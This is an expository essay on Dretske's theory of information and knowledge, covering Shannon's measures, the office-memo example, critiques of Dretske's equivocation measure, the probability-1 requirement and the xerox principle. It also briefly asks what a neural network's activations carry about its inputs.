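# Dretske's theory of information and knowledge, and what the internal states of a system carry about its inputs

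## What Dretske set out to explain

Dretske's theory of information is a philosophical account of how the state of one thing can carry information about another, and of how knowledge and belief could arise from such states. For example, if a thermometer on a living-room wall reads 72°F, anyone who looks at it can learn that the living room is at 72°F. If a house across town happens to be at 72°F too, the reading matches that temperature just as closely, but nobody could learn the house's temperature by looking at this thermometer. Matching a temperature is therefore not enough for the reading to carry information about it. Dretske set out to explain what such a reading carries information about, and why.

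Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, used a pair of rooms like these to illustrate his answer. The thermometer's reading depends, by natural law, on the temperature of its own room and not on that of the other. Given where it hangs, the thermometer would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F. Similarly, twenty rings in a stump indicate that the tree was twenty years old, and they did so before anyone thought of counting them.

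### The 1981 book and its aims

Fred Dretske (1932–2013) was an American philosopher who first took a degree in electrical engineering, at Purdue University in 1954. By then, the only philosophy course offered there had changed his career plans. He taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison from 1960 and at Stanford from 1988. In his first book, *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), he argued that a person sees that the soup is boiling only if it would not look the way it does unless it were boiling. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) keeps this counterfactual condition but applies it to physical states, so what matters is whether a state depends on the soup, regardless of how the soup looks to anyone.

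The book starts with something physical and builds up to the mind. In the first part, Dretske works out what information a signal carries. In the second, he uses this to explain perception and knowledge, taking knowledge to be belief caused by information. In the third, he tries to explain belief itself, including false belief, through the information-carrying roles that brain states acquire during learning.

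Dretske wanted a theory in which information comes before minds, as "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". Many cognitive scientists took the opposite view, treating information as something that minds impose on otherwise meaningless events. Dretske objected that a theory of mind ought to explain why people can interpret what reaches them and television sets cannot, and that a theory that begins with interpreters assumes the ability it is supposed to explain.

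Adams gives a decent argument in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* that information can exist before anyone knows what it indicates. Somebody has to be the first to learn any given fact, and if information brought that person to the knowledge, the information existed before anyone had the knowledge. Radiation from the early universe crossed space long before there were telescopes, and fingerprints are on a gun before a detective lifts them. This seems right about the dependence between print and finger. It is less clear that the argument settles what information the print carries, since that might still vary with what the detective already knows.

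Critics attacked this point early. In March 1983, Behavioral and Brain Sciences, a journal that prints articles together with replies from other specialists, published Dretske's summary of the book with twenty commentaries by twenty-two people and his response. Cambridge Core lists Gilbert Harman's "Knowledge and the relativity of information" and William Rozeboom's "Can information be de-cognized?" among the titles. Leiber, who reviewed the book, took the size of the exchange as a sign of its distinction. He thought the most instructive part was how Dretske laid out the steps from information to belief.

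### Source, signal, receiver, channel

Dretske borrowed his vocabulary from communication engineering. The source is the thing or place a signal is about, and it could have been in any of several conditions. For example, the living room might have been at 65°F or 80°F. The signal is the event or state that may carry information about the source, here the height of the mercury in a thermometer. The receiver is whoever or whatever the signal reaches. The channel is the set of dependencies that connect conditions at the source to signals at the receiver. In this case, mercury expands with heat, the tube does not leak, the scale is in the right place, and there is enough light to read it.

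The engineers used some of these words more narrowly. For Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the channel is the medium, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light, and the receiver is a device that rebuilds the message for a further "destination". Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, uses "source" for what someone knows and "receiver" for the person who knows it. He thinks there is always a channel between the two, except perhaps when a mind is aware of itself, and that a bad enough channel makes knowledge impossible. If the telephone line is cut or filled with noise, for example, a friend can no longer find out when you plan to arrive.

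Shannon's theory measures amounts, such as how much uncertainty there is at the source and how much of it a signal removes on average. The uncertainty at the source depends on how many messages someone might send and how probable each one is. Neither amount depends on what a message means, and Shannon was explicit that "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". This makes sense for engineering, because a telephone network has to cope with every message a caller might choose, so its designer needs to consider the whole set of possible messages and can ignore what any one of them means. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, Weaver concluded that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be equal in information, but he added that the engineering might still turn out to be relevant to meaning.

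A lantern in a tower might warn a town that an enemy is coming by sea. Shannon's mathematics can express how strongly the lantern depends on the enemy's route, but not what the lantern tells the town, which is that the enemy is coming by sea. Dretske also complained that the engineers' quantities are averages over all the signals that a channel might transmit. One can average how much information two messages carry, but not their contents, such as the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

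Others had seen parts of the problem. According to Adams, the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the new theory to the nervous system in the 1940s, including to patients who lose control of their movements when disease cuts off feedback through the spinal cord. Wiener too dealt with amounts of information and had no account of what the nerve signals were about. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap developed a theory of semantic content, but they defined it over the sentences of a language, and so took language and minds for granted. Dretske wanted to explain content without assuming either. He kept Shannon's idea of dependence between source and signal.

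Dependence of this kind shows up in conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A once one takes B as settled:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose a driver keeps a record for 100 mornings. The fuel tank is nearly empty on 30 of them, the warning light is on for 20, and both happen on 18. Going by this record, the probability of a nearly empty tank is 0.3, but it rises to 18/20, or 0.9, given that the light is on. People often confuse this with the probability that the light is on given a nearly empty tank, which is 18/30, or 0.6. A driver who wants to learn about the tank from the light needs the 0.9, the probability of the condition at the source given the signal. If the light had nothing to do with the fuel, the probability of a nearly empty tank would stay at 0.3 whether the light was on or off.

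A record like the driver's is only evidence about the probabilities. The temperature across town could match the living-room thermometer a hundred mornings in a row by luck. Dretske cares about the probabilities that lawful dependence supports, and he uses them to define what information a signal carries.

### Two kinds of meaning

People say that smoke means fire, and also that the word "fire" means fire. Dretske needed to distinguish these two kinds of meaning, and he took the distinction from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) compared spots that mean measles with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. It is contradictory to say that the spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles. But it makes sense to say that the three rings mean the bus is full, but the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice called the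 meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings nonnatural. Another of his tests is whether somebody meant something by the sign. The conductor meant something by the rings, or at least should have, but it does not follow from "those spots meant measles" that anybody meant anything by the spots.

Grice explained nonnatural meaning in terms of people's intentions. A photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man would make a husband suspicious whether someone showed it to him or he found it by accident. He would learn something from a drawing of the same scene only if he realised that the person who drew it intended to inform him and was not just doodling. Roughly, to mean something in the nonnatural sense is to try to produce a belief in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

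Nonnatural meaning depends on intentions and beliefs, which are states of mind, so a theory meant to explain the mind cannot begin with it. Dretske began with natural meaning and identified it with information. It follows that information has to be true. If a child with red spots does not have measles, then the spots never meant measles, and may have meant only that the child had eaten too many sweets. It also follows that people discover what things indicate rather than decide it. What smoke indicates would stay the same even if people agreed to change what the word "smoke" means.

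Computer scientists often use "information" more broadly, for anything stored in a database, so "Paris is the capital of Italy" counts as much as "Paris is the capital of France". Dretske did not object to this usage where truth makes no difference, but he thought it hopeless for a theory of knowledge, because nobody can know something false.

Because Dretske builds beliefs out of natural meaning, which cannot be false, he has to explain how beliefs and sentences can be false. Grice had noted in passing that his distinction did not rule out explaining nonnatural meaning in terms of natural meaning, but he did not try to explain it that way himself. As far as Adams could tell, Dretske was the first to see fully how the steps from natural to nonnatural meaning might connect.

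### Knowledge and the Gettier problem

The second part of the book takes up the older problem of what knowledge is. According to the analysis that textbooks call traditional, a person knows that something is so if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the "traditional" label is partly a convenient fiction, since it was mostly twentieth-century critics of the analysis who spelled it out.

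The lasting objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief came from a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963). Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that whatever the person correctly deduces from a justified belief is justified too. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. Smith believes his conclusion on good evidence, and it is true, but he does not know it, because the contents of his own pocket make it true and his evidence was about Jones.

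In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact, Jones is driving a rented car, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona.

Examples like these are much older than Gettier's paper. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who head for a mirage and find real water under a rock there. Bertrand Russell described a man who reads the right time off a stopped clock. An obvious repair is to require that the belief not rest on any falsehood. This deals with Smith, but it does not obviously deal with a man in a park who takes a perfect robot dog for a real one while a real dog lies hidden a few feet away. He correctly believes that there is a dog in the park, and he does not seem to have inferred this from anything false. Philosophers have tried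 many other repairs, and none has won wide acceptance.

Dretske suggested that justification was the wrong thing to repair. Good evidence can support a false belief, as Smith's did, but nothing can carry the information that something is so when it is not. Dretske also wanted to allow for knowledge in animals. A person who sees a half-full bottle of wine in good light needs no argument to know that there is wine left, and he wanted it to be at least possible that a frog or a dog knows things in the same way. Replacing justification does not automatically solve the problem, though. The Encyclopedia points out that many of the standard counterexamples also count against theories that replace justification with reliability or causation.

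### The order of the questions

Dretske's examples of signals range from fuel gauges to the discharge of a light-sensitive cell in the eye. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, also has internal states that depend on its input. It turns the input into numbers and passes them through layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list a layer produces for a given input is called that layer's activation. Training adjusts these computations until the network's outputs are good enough, but it does not produce a description of what the intermediate lists indicate about the input.

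Anyone who wants to say what a state carries about its inputs, whether the state is a column of mercury or an activation, has to answer several questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. How much does the state depend on the source? A thermometer that has stuck at 72°F carries nothing about the room.
2. What does it carry, put as a sentence about the source?
3. Which possibilities count? A prankster could have warmed the bulb with a match, and one has to decide whether that matters.
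4. What does the receiver already know, and does it change what the signal carries?
5. What should one say when the correlation is imperfect, as with a warning light that is right nine times in ten?
6. If someone forms a belief because of the signal, is the belief knowledge?
7. Does the state represent the source, so that it can be wrong about it, or does it only vary with it?
8. In a trained network, which experiments would show that an activation carries a piece of information, and which would show that the network represents anything by it?

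## Measuring how much a signal carries

Dretske used the bit, the unit of information in Shannon's theory, to measure how much more information a working thermometer carries than a stuck one. One bit is the information someone gets by learning which of two equally likely things happened, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails. Identifying one of four equally likely possibilities takes two bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough, and identifying one of eight takes three.

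More generally, the information that an outcome generates depends on how probable it was beforehand:

information generated by s = −log2 P(s)

Here log2 of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get that number. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 generates 3 bits, because 1/8 is 2 to the power −3. Less probable outcomes generate more bits, and an outcome that was certain generates none. For the driver, a nearly empty tank had a probability of 0.3 and a fuller one 0.7, so the first generates about 1.74 bits and the second about 0.51. The number of bits doesn't depend on how important the outcome is. A fair coin toss generates one bit whether it decides who washes up or who inherits a house.

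The entropy of the source is the average of these amounts over everything that could happen there, with each weighted by its probability. For the fuel tank it is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.88 bits. This is how uncertain the driver is, on average, before looking at the warning light.

### Three ways to send a memo

In Dretske's main example, eight office employees have to pick one of themselves for an unpleasant task, and their employer asks only to hear the outcome. They draw straws, Herman loses, and they send the employer a memo with Herman's name on it. The draw generated 3 bits of information. With sixteen employees, it would have generated 4.

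Dretske thinks that what matters for a theory of knowledge is how much of this reaches the employer. The memo's meaning in English does not determine that amount. To show that language makes no difference to the calculation, he compares the memo with crumbs. If one of eight mischievous boys has taken a cookie and Junior has crumbs on his lips, we can calculate in the same way how much information the crumbs carry about who took it.

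The calculation needs one more quantity, equivocation, which is the uncertainty about the source that remains once the signal has arrived. For a particular memo r it is

E(r) = −Σ P(s given r) × log2 P(s given r)

where the sum runs over the eight employees s who might have drawn the short straw. Averaging E(r) over all the memos that might arrive, weighted by how often each one does, gives the equivocation of the whole channel, E. Then

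transmitted information = generated information − E

With eight employees and eight possible memos, there are 64 conditional probabilities. Their values depend on how the office works, and Dretske considers three arrangements.

Suppose first that everyone is honest and careful, so the memo always arrives and always names the right person. If the memo names Herman, the probability that it was Herman is 1, and the same goes for the other names. The equivocation is therefore zero, and the memo carries all 3 bits.

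Now suppose that the messenger loses the memo and cannot remember the name, so he writes down one of the eight names at random and happens to pick the right one, Herman's. Whichever name he writes, each employee still has a 1/8 chance of having drawn the short straw. The equivocation is 3 bits, so the memo carries 0 bits. The memo is true and gives the employer a true belief, but the employer could not have learned anything from it.

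In the last arrangement, the employees are worried about Barbara's health and agree to write "Herman" if she draws the short straw. A memo naming Herman leaves him and Barbara each with a probability of 1/2, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Such memos arrive a quarter of the time. Each of the other six names appears an eighth of the time and leaves no uncertainty, and Barbara's name never appears. The average equivocation is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 6/8 × 0 = 0.25 bits, and the channel transmits 2.75 bits.

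Dretske thinks these results match ordinary judgments about knowledge. An employer can learn from the memo that Herman was chosen if the messenger is honest, but not if the messenger guesses. The employer also cannot learn this if the staff are protecting Barbara, because the memo would not rule out that she was chosen.

Three quarters of a bit makes sense as an average over many messages. Shannon proved that the entropy of a source is the lowest average number of binary digits per message needed to encode a long series of messages. Suppose the protective office sends its memos every week as strings of 0s and 1s. Eight names would normally take three digits each. But "Herman" comes up twice as often as any other name and "Barbara" never does, so the staff can write Herman as 00 and give the other six names three digits each (010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111). A quarter of the memos then take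 two digits and the rest take three, for an average of 2.75.

The memos' entropy equals the transmitted information here only because the draw completely determines the memo. The lazy messenger's memos vary as much as honest ones and also take three digits each to encode, but all of that variation comes from the messenger. Engineers call such variation noise, which Lombardi, Holik and Vanni (2015), in *What is Shannon information?*, define as the average information received at the destination that the source did not generate. The information a channel transmits equals the entropy of the source minus the equivocation, and also the entropy of what arrives minus the noise. For the lazy messenger, both come to 3 − 3 = 0.

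### One memo at a time

Suppose the employees are still protecting Barbara, but this week Nancy draws the short straw and the memo names her. Only Nancy's drawing it could have produced that memo, so the memo is a perfectly reliable sign that she did. Yet the channel has not changed, and it still transmits an average of 2.75 bits, less than the 3 bits that the draw generated. If every memo carried only that average amount, even this one would not carry the information that Nancy drew the short straw.

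This is why Dretske in 1981 measured the equivocation of each particular signal rather than the average. The "Nancy" memo leaves no equivocation and so carries 3 bits, while the "Herman" memo leaves 1 bit and so carries 2. Judging whether a particular memo is enough to learn from requires the figure for that memo.

Averages can also hide signals that leave people less certain. Transmitted information is never negative, so on average a signal cannot make the receiver more uncertain about the source. But say a friend is at home with a probability of 0.9, and is otherwise equally likely to be at any of ten other places. The uncertainty about her location is about 0.8 bits. If she always answers the phone at home and does not answer today, the caller learns that she is out, but the uncertainty rises to 3.3 bits because the ten other places are equally likely.

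### A flaw in the measure

Dretske's measure of how much a single signal r carries about a state s is the information that s generates minus the equivocation of r:

I(s, r) = −log2 P(s) − E(r)

Lombardi (2005), in *Dretske, Shannon's Theory and the Interpretation of Information*, argued that Dretske's changes to Shannon's theory have formal but repairable defects. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* shows the main problem most clearly. Dretske wanted to get away from averages, but E(r) is still an average over all the states the source might be in, so for a given signal it has the same value for every state. The measure can therefore give different results for two states only if their probabilities differed before the signal arrived, regardless of how the signal changed those probabilities.

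In an example with numbers from Dretske's book, a source has four equally likely states, and a signal leaves them with probabilities of 0.07, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.06. Each state generates 2 bits, and about 1.04 bits of uncertainty remain after the signal, so his measure gives about 0.96 bits for every state.

| State | Probability before | Probability after | Dretske's measure (bits) | log2 (after / before) |
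|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.96 | −1.84 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.68 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.96 | −1.84 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.96 | −2.06 |

The measure does not distinguish between B and D, even though the signal made B more than three times as likely and D less than a quarter as likely. I don't think one can rescue the measure by replying that only one of the four states is actual and that Dretske never meant it to apply to the others.

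 If the actual state is A, the signal points firmly towards B and is misleading, but it still scores 0.96 bits about A.

Scarantino's replacement, in the last column, is a measure that Robert Fano published in 1961: the logarithm of a state's probability after the signal divided by its probability before. It is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the probability stays the same. Bayesian philosophers, who study how evidence bears on hypotheses, use the same formula as one measure of support. In the driver's case, the warning light raises the probability of a nearly empty tank from 0.3 to 0.9, so the measure is 1.58 bits for that state. The light lowers the probability of a fuller tank from 0.7 to 0.1, which gives −2.81 bits.

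The philosopher of physics Christopher Timpson also found that Dretske's measure can be well above zero even if the signal has nothing to do with the source. This problem doesn't appear in the four-state case because its states start out equally likely. Suppose the warning light is broken and comes on at random. The probability of a nearly empty tank stays at 0.3 and the uncertainty stays at 0.88 bits, but a nearly empty tank generates 1.74 bits, so by Dretske's measure the broken light carries 0.86 bits about it. If the tank were nearly empty only one morning in a thousand, the figure would be almost 10 bits. Fano's measure gives zero in both cases.

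Lombardi and colleagues describe the mistake differently. They write that correctly averaging Dretske's individual amounts does not give Shannon's transmitted information. This seems wrong, at least for the formula above. That formula divides the information badly among the states, but the average is exactly right if one weights each combination of state and signal by how often it occurs. In the protective office, a quarter of the memos carry 2 bits and three quarters carry 3, which gives the correct average of 2.75 bits.

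Lombardi also held that the repair preserves Dretske's general proposal, and with Fano's measure it does. Dretske wanted to say that a signal tells someone that s is so only if it carries as much information about s as s generates. On Fano's measure, a signal can carry at most −log2 P(s) about s, which is the amount s generates, and it carries that much only if it raises the probability of s to 1. On Dretske's own measure, the "Nancy" memo carries 3 bits about Herman's having drawn the short straw, because it has no equivocation. That is as much as Herman's drawing it would have generated, even though the memo rules Herman out. Fano's measure excludes such cases without the further conditions Dretske needed.

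A signal can carry many bits in favour of something that remains unlikely. A signal that raises the probability of a rare disease from one in a million to one in a thousand carries about 10 bits in favour of the disease, but the patient still almost certainly does not have it. Dretske's account depends on whether the signal carries all the information that the state generates, however much that is.

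### Whether the theory needs Shannon

Dretske used a claim about amounts of information to support his definition of what a signal carries. He argued that a signal must carry as much information as a fact generates, and must therefore make the fact certain, which is the core of the definition. Timpson thinks that nothing in Shannon's theory supports the definition, and that Dretske could have stated it without mentioning bits. This is a much stronger conclusion than that the formula needs repair.

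Besides the broken measure, Timpson pointed to a difficulty that Dretske himself had raised. Working out how much information Edith generates by playing tennis requires a list of everything else she might have been doing, with probabilities. She might have gone to the hairdresser or gone jogging, but it is unclear whether jogging is one possibility or many, since she could have jogged in any direction and at various speeds. Dretske answered that he did not need the absolute amounts, only the comparison between what the signal carries and what the fact generates. Timpson replied that if neither amount is well defined, the difference between them is not well defined either.

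Dretske has a better answer than Timpson allows. If a signal makes it certain that Edith is playing tennis, no uncertainty remains, however finely one divides the alternatives. If it leaves some chance that she is at the hairdresser's, some uncertainty remains however one divides them. So the comparison can have a definite result even though the amounts have no definite values. But this answer works only because the comparison tests whether the probability of tennis is 1, which one can check directly. Timpson anticipated this kind of retreat and said that it makes going through amounts superfluous. That seems right about the definition, but it does not follow that the amounts are useless, since they also apply to signals that fall short of certainty, where Dretske's definition does not help.

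Part of the disagreement is about what Shannon's theory covers. Timpson thinks the quantity of information belongs to a source, not to any single message. It measures how far one can compress what the source produces over a long run, so the 2.75 bits describe the office's habits rather than any particular memo. Lombardi and colleagues object that entropy can hardly be an average amount of information unless single outcomes have amounts to average, and they think Dretske was wrong to believe he was adding something new by assigning such amounts. They also point out that a traditional telephone turns sound pressure into a proportional electric current without encoding anything. Someone who defines information by compression has to say that the call carries information because one could have encoded it, which Lombardi and colleagues accept is consistent but roundabout. Scarantino is even further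 from Timpson's view and thinks Dretske used too little of Shannon's theory, since Fano's measure directly quantifies how far a signal supports each state of the source.

Dretske later claimed less for the mathematics. In a late paper, he returned to the "Nancy" memo and presented the case against his earlier view. The employer who trusts it would have trusted a "Herman" memo just as readily, and a chronic liar does not become a source of knowledge by happening to tell the truth once. He also imagined a meter that is accurate below 100 and erratic above. Someone who doesn't know about the fault reads 84 and believes it. The meter would not have read 84 unless that were the value, but the same person would also have believed a reading of 104. Users who knew about the fault could ignore every reading above 100, which would in effect give them a different and perfectly reliable channel.

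Whether the "Nancy" memo carries 3 bits or less depends on which other signals one counts when calculating the equivocation. If one counts only the memos that would have made the employer believe Nancy got the job, the equivocation is zero. If one counts every memo that would have produced a belief about who got the job, the "Herman" memo is included and the equivocation is 0.25. A sceptic would count every belief that any signal might have produced, in which case no channel is free of equivocation and nobody knows anything. Dretske declined to choose between these in the paper. He thought the choice belonged to the theory of knowledge, and that communication theory is "at best, a tool one can use to express solutions" reached by other means.

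## Stating what a signal carries

The "Nancy" memo carries 3 bits, but Herman's or Tom's drawing the short straw would also have generated 3 bits, so the number alone does not tell anyone who drew it. To get from an amount to a sentence such as "Nancy drew the short straw", Dretske's 1981 book sets three conditions. A signal carries the information that s is F, where s is something at the source and F is a property it might have, only if:

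- the signal carries as much information about s as s's being F generates;
- s really is F;
- the information that the signal carries about s comes from s's being F, and not from some other property of s that happens to generate the same amount.

Adams uses an election to explain the condition on amounts of information. The fact that Bush won generated more information than the fact that a Republican ran or that somebody won, so a message that carries only as much information as those facts generated cannot carry the information that Bush won. Similarly, the protective office's "Herman" memo carries 2 bits, which is too little to carry the information that Herman drew the short straw, because his drawing it generates 3. The condition that s really is F deals with an oddity of Dretske's measure, by which the "Nancy" memo also carries 3 bits about Herman.

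An example shows why Dretske also needed the condition about where the information comes from. A machine draws a card from a box. The cards are red or blue and square or round, with all four combinations equally likely. The machine draws a red square card, and a light comes on, as it does for every square card. The light carries 1 bit about the card, which is as much as the card's being red generates, and the card is red. But the bit comes from the card's shape, so nobody could learn its colour from the light.

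A signal meets all three conditions if it makes it certain that s is F. Dretske used this to define informational content. For a signal r to carry the information that s is F, it is both necessary and sufficient that

P(s is F given r and k) = 1, and P(s is F given k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source, which for now we can assume is nothing relevant. Given the light, the probability that the card is square is 1 and the probability that it is red is 1/2, so the light carries the information that the card is square but not that it is red. The probability must be below 1 without the signal because a signal cannot inform anyone of something already certain, so no signal carries the information that the card is either red or not red.

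The definition uses the probability of the condition at the source given the signal, not the probability of the signal given the condition, so an instrument's false alarms matter but its misses do not. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, one of the 1983 commentators, objected in *Probability and information* that no real particle counter would meet the definition, because every counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms. He is right about the false alarms. If one click in a hundred has another cause, a click makes it only 0.99 probable that a particle arrived. But if a counter detects only half the particles and never clicks without one, each click still carries the information that a particle has arrived.

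By Dretske's definition, the driver's warning light does not carry the information that the tank is nearly empty, because it raised the probability of a nearly empty tank only to 0.9.

### Why the probability has to be 1

That result seems harsh, because most drivers would rely on such a light. As Chater (1989) put the worry in *Information and Information Processing*, someone can surely learn from a friend that the cat is outside, even though there is a small chance that the friend is mistaken. Dretske gave three arguments against allowing a probability below 1.

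One of Dretske's arguments for requiring a probability of 1 is that a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction, which he found unacceptable. Suppose a probability above 0.9 were enough, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that a card is red and 0.91 probable that it is square. The signal would then carry the information that the card is red and the information that it is square. But the probability that it is both could be as low as 0.82, in which case the signal would not carry the information that the card is a red square.

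Chater restated the problem using a lottery in which people scratch a ticket to see whether it has won. If there are enough tickets, anyone who buys a losing one already has a probability of losing above whatever threshold one has chosen. Buying the ticket would therefore carry the information that it will lose, and scratching it would reveal nothing new. Yet it would be crazy to buy a ticket and never scratch it. Someone who bought many losing tickets would have the information that each one would lose, but perhaps not the information that all of them would.

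Another argument relies on what Dretske called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing about the original, and Dretske thought that information could not flow along a chain unless this principle held. If carrying information required only a probability of at least 0.9, the principle could fail after two steps. If B has a probability of 0.91 given C, and A has a probability of 0.91 given B, the probability of A given C can fall to 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, which is below the threshold even though both steps meet it. Chater gives the example of a row of dominoes, each of which will probably knock over the next. If each has a 0.91 chance of doing so, the chance that a fall travels through 49 links is below 1%.

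Suppes accepted these calculations but denied that they were objections. Two likely things may be less likely together, as is ordinary in probability, and people rightly become more sceptical of a conclusion as it depends on more pieces of evidence. People also make mistakes when they pass things on, so we should expect information to decay with copying, and Suppes said that "we plan for it, we allow for it".

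This reply is good if carrying information is a matter of degree. Dretske's arguments work against someone who keeps an all-or-nothing relation and lowers the threshold, but Suppes did not need a threshold. Chater mentions the compromise of choosing a threshold for each situation that is high enough to avoid problems there. He found it unappealing because one would have to analyse the situation and decide what to calculate before knowing what any signal in it carried. The compromise also has the odd result that adding dominoes to the end of a row could change what information the fall of the first domino carries about the second.

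But Suppes's picture of gradual decay does not fit every chain. The figure of 0.83 assumes that each copy depends only on the one before it, as with photocopies. Suppose that 95% of the birds in a zoo can fly, and a sign correctly identifies the animal in one enclosure as a penguin. The sign makes it certain that the animal is a bird, and the probability that a bird in the zoo can fly is 0.95. But given the sign, the probability that this animal can fly is zero. So when the probabilities are not both 1, the xerox principle can fail completely and at once unless the chain has the right structure. When both are exactly 1, the principle holds for any chain. If every bird in the zoo could fly, the penguin could too. This gives Dretske a better argument for requiring a probability of 1 than the one about noise building up.

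His remaining argument concerns knowledge. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. The probability of red is 0.94, but Dretske thought it clear that nobody could know the ball was red just from knowing what was in the bag, so he saw no reason to say that anyone has the information that it is red. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would not help, since the same problem arises with a bag in which more than 99% of the balls are red. He concluded that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge.

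Suppes's commentary does not answer this argument. He recognised that Dretske wanted a condition strong enough for knowledge, but thought that this condition departed from how people use the word "information". He imagined calling his lawyer's office for urgent advice while the lawyer is on vacation. The staff do not know where the lawyer is, but they have information about his location. He was due to fly into New York yesterday and to be in Washington tomorrow, so he is almost certainly somewhere on the East Coast.

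Dretske could say that the office has the information that the lawyer made these plans, which is information about his whereabouts but not the information that he is on the East Coast. That seems right but incomplete, because the caller wants to know how good a guide the plans are to the lawyer's location. Under Dretske's definition, a plan does not carry the information that he is there, whether it is one that people nearly always keep or one that they usually abandon.

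Suppes also thought that one of the book's most serious flaws was its lack of a sophisticated treatment of continuous quantities, such as mass and distance. Since the nineteenth century, physicists have reported measurements of such quantities with a standard error, which indicates how far off the measurement is likely to be. Here too one could give the signal a weaker content. A gauge that reads 100 and is never wrong by more than 2 carries the information that the pressure is between 98 and 102. But the usual bell-shaped curve for errors gives even very large errors some small probability, so no such range has a probability of 1. Unless one may ignore some possibilities, few instruments will carry any information about the quantity they measure.

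### Truth, and many contents at once

Information has to be true under this definition, because if a signal makes it certain that s is F, then s is F. Dretske argued in *The Metaphysics of Information* that talk of "false information" no more shows that some information is false than the existence of decoy ducks shows that some ducks are not animals. If a clerk at an information booth sends a traveller 400 miles in the wrong direction, the clerk cannot reply that the traveller asked only for information, not true information.

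A probability of 1 does not guarantee truth when there are infinitely many possibilities. A dart thrown at random has a probability of 1 of missing any exact point you choose, yet it lands on some point. The 1981 theory avoids this small technical problem by separately requiring that s is F.

A statement can be true and carry no information, like the lazy messenger's memo. Dretske said that he knew almost nothing about quantum electrodynamics but could state as many truths about it as an expert by asserting every proposition on the subject and then its negation. Half of his statements would be true, but none would inform anyone because, unlike the expert's, they would not depend on the facts.

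A signal usually carries many pieces of information. Anything that carries the information that a card is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is a parallelogram, that it is not a circle, and that it is either a circle or a square. Dretske says the additional contents are nested in the original one. The information that t is G is nested in s's being F if s's being F carries the information that t is G. Nesting can depend on logic or definition, as with the square, or on how the world works. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button.

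A signal can carry many pieces of information at once, so we can't expect a single sentence to state *the* information in it. The meaning of a sentence is more limited. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words mean only that, although his saying them may also carry the information that he speaks English and that he dislikes the host. This difference will matter for belief, because a signal that carries the information that a card is square also carries the information that it is a parallelogram, but someone who believes that the card is square need not have any opinion about parallelograms.

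Dretske restricted his definition to contents of the form "s is F", in which the predicate F is part of the content but the choice of s is not. Two stumps that each have forty rings carry different information because each is connected to a different tree, but nothing in the rings specifies which tree that is. Chater points out that the definition therefore covers the information that an apple is red rather than green, but not the information that this apple, rather than that one, is red.

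Chater thought this restriction unnecessary. Suppose someone hears snoring from a room with two dogs, and a friend looks in and whispers "Fido". The whisper seems to carry the information that Fido, not Rover, is asleep. Or suppose an undercover policeman visiting a bank robber agrees with a colleague outside that he will put on his coat before leaving only if none of the gang is armed. The colleague can learn from the coat that none of the gang is armed, even though that proposition does not attach a property to one particular object. Chater therefore let the content be any proposition that has a probability of 1 given the signal. This seems a harmless improvement, and the arguments about conjunction and copying still hold.

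### Coincidence

The definition depends on getting the probabilities right, and a coincidence like the one between the living-room thermometer and the house across town does not affect them. Dretske gave a similar example with telephones. Suppose that, by chance, A dials B's number whenever C dials D's. D's phone then rings whenever A is calling B, but its ringing carries no information about what A is doing. Tea leaves likewise carry no information about your future, even if someone reading them happens to describe it correctly. A barometer is different because it depends on atmospheric conditions, and so indirectly on the weather to come.

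In another of Dretske's examples, all of Herman's children happen to have measles, and Alice is one of them. Dretske denied that her being Herman's child carries the information that she has measles, because it is only a coincidence that all of Herman's children have it. A short note on the example, *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals*, explains this in terms of the probability that Alice has measles given only that she is Herman's child. The fact that she has measles is not part of what is given, and including it would trivially make the probability 1.

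The probabilities in Dretske's theory reflect lawful dependence, which in the case of Herman's children means how being his child affects a person's chances of catching measles. If the probabilities were only actual frequencies, the probability that a child of Herman's has measles would be 1, because all of his children happen to have it.

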